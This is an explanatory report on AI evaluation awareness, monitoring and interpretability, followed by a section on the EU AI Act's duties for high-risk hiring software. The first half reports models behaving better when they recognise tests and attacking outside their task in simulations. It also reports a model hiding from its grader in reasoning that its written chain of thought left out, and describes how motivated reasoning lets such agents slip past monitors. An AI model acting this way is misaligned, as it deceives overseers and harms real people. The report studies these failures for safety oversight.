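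### When a model recognises a test

Test results predict a system's behaviour in use only if it behaves the same way in both. A network that reads X-rays cannot deliberately treat a test image differently, but an agent can work out from its surroundings that someone may be testing it, and this can distort the result in either direction. If it believes the websites around it are fake, it may attack them because it expects no victims, and the test will overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the agent realises that researchers are checking whether it behaves well and so behaves better than usual, as it may.

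Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks that it recognises as tests of its conduct and in 10% of all other tasks. If it recognises a share r of the tasks, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

r × 0.1% + (1 − r) × 10%

Now suppose its maker releases a new version that is better at recognising tests but otherwise the same.

| Situation | Share of tasks taken for tests (r) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
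| Old version, in testing | 90% | 1.1% |
| New version, in testing | 99% | 0.2% |
| Either version, in use | 1% | 9.9% |

In the tests, misbehaviour falls by a factor of more than five, although nothing has changed for the people who use the model. Running a million more tests would measure the 0.2% very precisely but would not bring it any closer to 9.9%.

In AISI's test, the newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the challenge was a test of alignment. So Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

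How often models recognise a test depends on how researchers look for it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of the simulated challenges. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the challenge was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question, but a count of unprompted remarks can clearly miss a good deal. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* puts the share of transcripts in which it privately considered that it was being tested at about 29%. (IST is the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.)

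The other kind of suspicion, that the surroundings are fake, was most common in GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and every other model in fewer than 10%. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in these simulations before its public release, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more attack activity than with OpenAI's earlier models. Some of that increase may reflect a correct belief that nobody could get hurt, but the attacks were still outside the task the model had been given.

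Bad conduct still matters when a model calls its surroundings fake, because the model may be wrong. Mythos 5 called a real person simulated. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its staff's real use of a model. At that rate, an agent doing a million real tasks might treat the people it harms as unreal in 7,600 of them.

Good behaviour in a test calls for the same caution. In an evaluation of whether models sabotage safety research, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted, but UK AISI could not rule out that recognising the evaluation had changed their behaviour. OpenAI makes tests less recognisable by replaying real conversations. This is harder with an agent, because researchers have to simulate the result of each new action.

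### What a monitor can tell

If tests may mislead, monitoring the agent in use matters more. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can judge, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as it should. Usually another AI model monitors the agent by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. The monitor can stop the agent or alert a person. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening.

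Motivated reasoning is particularly hard for a monitor of this kind to handle. If an agent writes that the maintainer is a character in the exercise and that contacting him is therefore allowed, a monitor that accepts the premise will approve the action. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason. A simpler program that compares each web address with a list of permitted ones would have blocked contact with the maintainer, whatever the agent had written. In many of the replays, the agent's reasoning contained no argument about harm for a monitor to assess. Depending on the model, it mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the agent attacked.

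Even a faithful chain of thought may not be enough for a monitor to catch misconduct. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes between faithfulness, meaning that a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer, and monitorability, meaning that a particular monitor can use it to detect a particular thing. In one case study, a monitor for security problems did badly although there was evidence that the model represented the relevant information internally and that this information influenced what it did. In another, a monitor succeeded although nobody had established that the chain of thought was faithful. An operator therefore has to measure how often each monitor misses the conduct it is meant to catch.

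### Whether someone has to look inside

Medical critics of explanation could argue that trials on patients are a better source of trust, but this argument is weaker for a system that may behave well only during the trial. That possibility is the main reason some researchers want to examine frontier models from the inside. In their field, mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out which internal patterns represent which concepts and how the network combines them.

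In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers grow AI models more than they build them, and so cannot predict or rule out tendencies such as deceiving people or seeking power. A deceptive model would hide the evidence from anyone who only observed its behaviour. Amodei wants something like a brain scan that would reveal such tendencies directly, and sets 2027 as the date by which interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model. As a sign of progress, the essay describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some using interpretability tools.

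Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied the next month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They think the aim itself is probably unrealistic. Like the weather, a model's behaviour comes from an enormous number of small interactions. They doubt that anyone can compress these into an account short enough for a person to understand without losing what matters. They add that more than a decade of effort has produced little of practical use. They favour studying a model's interior from the top down, by finding broad patterns of activity that go with something like honesty and learning to control them, without tracing each mechanism.

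Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, took a position between the two in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Current tools capture only part of what happens in a network, and a search that finds no deception cannot show that there is none. Nanda thinks testing from outside has a comparable weakness, because a capable model could fake its behaviour. He thinks neither approach is likely to give high confidence. Interpretability is still worth having as one imperfect safeguard among several, since a model would have to get past all of them.

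Evidence from 2026 supports Amodei's claim that outputs can leave out something important. IST describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the program grading it but wrote none of this in its chain of thought, so a monitor reading only the text would have missed it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model knows that some of its actions are transgressive. AISI had no comparable evidence for the July incident. Its researchers relied on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and they acknowledge that both come from the system under investigation and are hard to verify.

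The same incident is also the best argument for bounding, characterising and monitoring AI systems without explaining them. AISI detected the attack from network traffic, stopped it by shutting down the machines, and learned from the replays that a prohibition worked far better than information about the victim. It did all this without looking inside the model. Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about the harm and then attacked, so even a reliable internal scan showing that it represented the action as wrong would not have been enough to predict that it would refrain.

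In the July test, blocking internet access would have helped more than any explanation of the model's behaviour. An agent that needs the internet for its ordinary work cannot be made safe so easily, and if it can also recognise tests, its operators will have little evidence of how it behaves unobserved. An internal detector that showed when the model identified its surroundings as a test would be valuable for such an agent, even without a full account of how the model works. Like any monitor, it would produce false alarms and misses. To measure these errors, researchers would need cases in which they already knew whether the model had identified its surroundings as a test, and at present they rely mostly on the model's own reports.

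## The EU AI Act: the three steps as legal duties

The European Union is turning the three steps into legal duties for some uses of AI, although no law required the UK AI Security Institute to restrict its agents' internet access or OpenAI to test its chatbot for flattery. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets special rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, though cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

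Software that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III. Suppose a company sells a program that scores applications for warehouse jobs, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the seller is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

### From intended purpose to incident report

| Duty | Who must act | What it means for the ranking software | Evidence that results |
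|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse (Articles 3 and 9) | Provider | Limit the software to warehouse jobs; assess what happens if recruiters also try it on managers | Statement of purpose, list of risks |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Reduce the risks, test against thresholds set in advance, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Risk file, test results |
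| Accuracy and known limits (Articles 13 and 15) | Provider | Declare how accurate the software is and what makes it less so | Instructions for use |
| Logging (Articles 12 and 26) | Provider builds it in; chain keeps the logs | Record events automatically; keep the logs for at least six months | Logs |
| Monitoring by the provider (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the software is in use | Monitoring plan and data |
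| Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26) | Chain | Watch the software; if it seems to present a risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the authority | Notices of risk |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, after any warning from the chain | Report to the authority within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases | Incident reports |

The software might not enforce the limit to warehouse jobs. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so the provider might have to build in a check that rejects applications for other jobs. Without such a check, the limit depends on the chain. *Article 26* in the European Commission's text requires the chain to take measures to follow the instructions. The chain must also tell applicants that it is using the software on them.

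The provider largely chooses what accuracy means. If it trained the software on recruiters' past choices, an accuracy of 90% may mean only that the software agrees with those recruiters nine times in ten. The software could then score well while overlooking the same kinds of applicants the recruiters did. *Article 13* in the European Commission's text requires the instructions to state which measure of accuracy was used and any foreseeable circumstances that could change the figure. The instructions have to give results for particular groups only "when appropriate".

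Comparing results by ethnicity requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally stops companies from using. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if no other data will do, provided they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so the chain could run its own check, though it is not required to.

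Providers of hiring software certify that they have met the requirements, and no outside body has to test the product before it goes on sale.

An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. If the chain used a general chatbot to rank applicants, Article 25 would probably make the chain the provider of a new high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would then have to supply documentation, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes". But the maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

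### What recruiters and applicants must be able to understand

Other duties concern understanding. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, guard against trusting it too readily, and overrule it. A recruiter who sees a score of 82 needs to know at least whether it is a probability, a rank or a measure of resemblance to past employees. The provider can explain what the score means without knowing why one applicant scored 82 and another 64.

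Article 86 applies to most Annex III systems. If a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The chain owes affected applicants this explanation, although it did not build the software. The provider has to describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable".

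Suppose 300 people apply and the chain interviews the top 30. A recruiter has read those 30 applications and can give ordinary reasons for choosing among them. Nobody has read the application ranked 140th. The Danish case worker had looked at the page and could tell a company that its document lacked a signature, but for this application the recruiter has only the ranking. Someone could read it now and find reasons to reject it, but those reasons would have played no part in the decision. The same may be true of the reasons a second model produces to explain the first model's ranking.

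The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers some of these cases. When a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions obtaining an explanation only in a recital, which is part of its non-binding preamble. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave no right to have a particular decision explained. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people to exercise their rights, which in practice requires an explanation.

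In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled largely in favour of a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Saying how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. The court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, a chain that never looks below rank 30 would struggle to argue that a person made the decision.

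Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome does not require looking inside the model. The chain could change the applicant's two years of warehouse experience to four, run the ranking again and report that the application would have come 25th. This report would be true however the software works, because it is the result of a test. It would also be incomplete, because a different postcode might have helped just as much, and the chain might not have tested that or might choose not to report it.

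Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because of this and because it covers only high-risk systems. The article's main addition is to cover decisions that a person makes using the software's output. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. Telling the applicant only that software ranked them 140th would not meet that standard.

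### Measurement, explanation or both

Legal scholars disagree about how much the Act demands beyond measurement. Some read Article 13 as in effect requiring explainability, because they doubt that people can interpret an output without knowing how the system reached it. Recital 72 of the preamble supports this reading, since it says that providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can "understand how the AI system works" as well as its strengths and limitations.

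Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) took the opposite view of the draft law in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*. They argued that the draft neither required explainable AI nor banned black boxes, and relied instead on documentation and human oversight. The final wording on selling a system fits this reading better. Every provider must test and declare accuracy, but features that explain outputs matter only "where applicable", and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

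Article 86 makes it harder to treat measurement as a full substitute for explanation. A provider may be able to sell an accurate ranking program that no one can explain, but an employer who uses it will have to give reasons to the people it rejects. The Act therefore requires measurements before a system goes on sale and reasons after it has contributed to a harmful decision. Robbins, and Babic and colleagues, would have gone further and kept opaque systems out of such decisions altogether.

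### The timetable after the Omnibus

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act applies; the original date for the Annex III duties |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due |
| 2 December 2027 | Main high-risk duties apply to Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main high-risk duties apply to Annex I products, including medical devices |
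| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus delayed only the sections that define high-risk systems and set out the main requirements. The articles on monitoring by providers, incident reports and the right to an explanation are in another chapter, so they have formally applied since August 2026. They can have little effect yet, because they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates.

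Systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply are also exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for use by public authorities. The exemption covers new copies of the same model, so a company that first sells its ranking software in November 2027 could go on selling it unchanged for years. This gives providers a reason to leave a system unchanged, although they may need to retrain it to keep it accurate as the applicants change. The law does not specify whether retraining alone would count as a significant change in design.

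The delay in the technical standards was one of the main reasons for the postponement. These standards are meant to turn words such as "appropriate" into methods that an engineer can follow. A provider that complies with the official ones can presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover. In July 2026 the European Union still described the delay as an obstacle. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready.

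The monitoring template has become voluntary. The original version of Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. Now the Commission only has to publish guidance that includes a template, three months before the hiring duties begin. The EU made this change so that providers can fit the monitoring to their own organisation. But two providers may then record different things, which would make it harder for an authority to tell whose software is performing worse.

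### What the duties leave open

No article specifies how many suitable applicants the software may wrongly reject. The provider sets its own thresholds and decides what remaining risk is acceptable, though an authority can object later. The chain must suspend the software when it has reason to think the software presents a risk, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

The American workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on for their NIST report suggest that companies will struggle to fill this gap themselves. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline for performance, and wanted agreement on which deviations from it should trigger a review. They also asked who should do the monitoring and how often. The Act gives monitoring duties to both provider and deployer but sets no schedule. Another participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own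 compliance. The report doesn't measure how common these concerns are, and it concentrates on generative AI, but the same problems arise with a ranking program.

One of them is the lack of correct answers to check against. Like the bank that refuses a loan, the chain never learns how the 270 applicants it did not interview would have done. Although the Act does not require it, the chain could learn more by also interviewing ten people chosen at random from the lower ranks, as a hospital could withhold a sample of sepsis alerts.

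The provider knows even less than the chain. Article 72 requires it to actively collect performance data, which "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. The chain must report risks and serious incidents, and must otherwise inform the provider "where relevant", but no article clearly obliges the chain to send routine hiring results. Article 25 requires a written agreement under which component suppliers help the provider, but it requires no similar agreement with customers. A provider could ask for the results in its sales contract if its customers agreed to share them.

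Harms that nobody reports are harder still to detect. A breach of discrimination law can count as a serious incident, but the reporting process starts only when someone recognises a failure, as with US medical-device reports and vehicle recalls. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the authority. An applicant who receives a polite rejection seldom has such grounds. Rao and colleagues cite research on how incident reports could capture a harm spread across thousands of people when no single case reveals it.

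Suppose the software lowers the scores of applicants over 50, so that 15% of them get interviews instead of 20%. An employer with 40 such applicants would interview about six instead of eight. Fair software would also lead to six or fewer interviews more than a quarter of the time by chance, so a careful employer would see nothing wrong. Across 100 such employers, 600 people would get interviews instead of 800, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The provider or an authority could find this gap by adding up the figures, but only if the employers had recorded applicants' ages and shared who got an interview.
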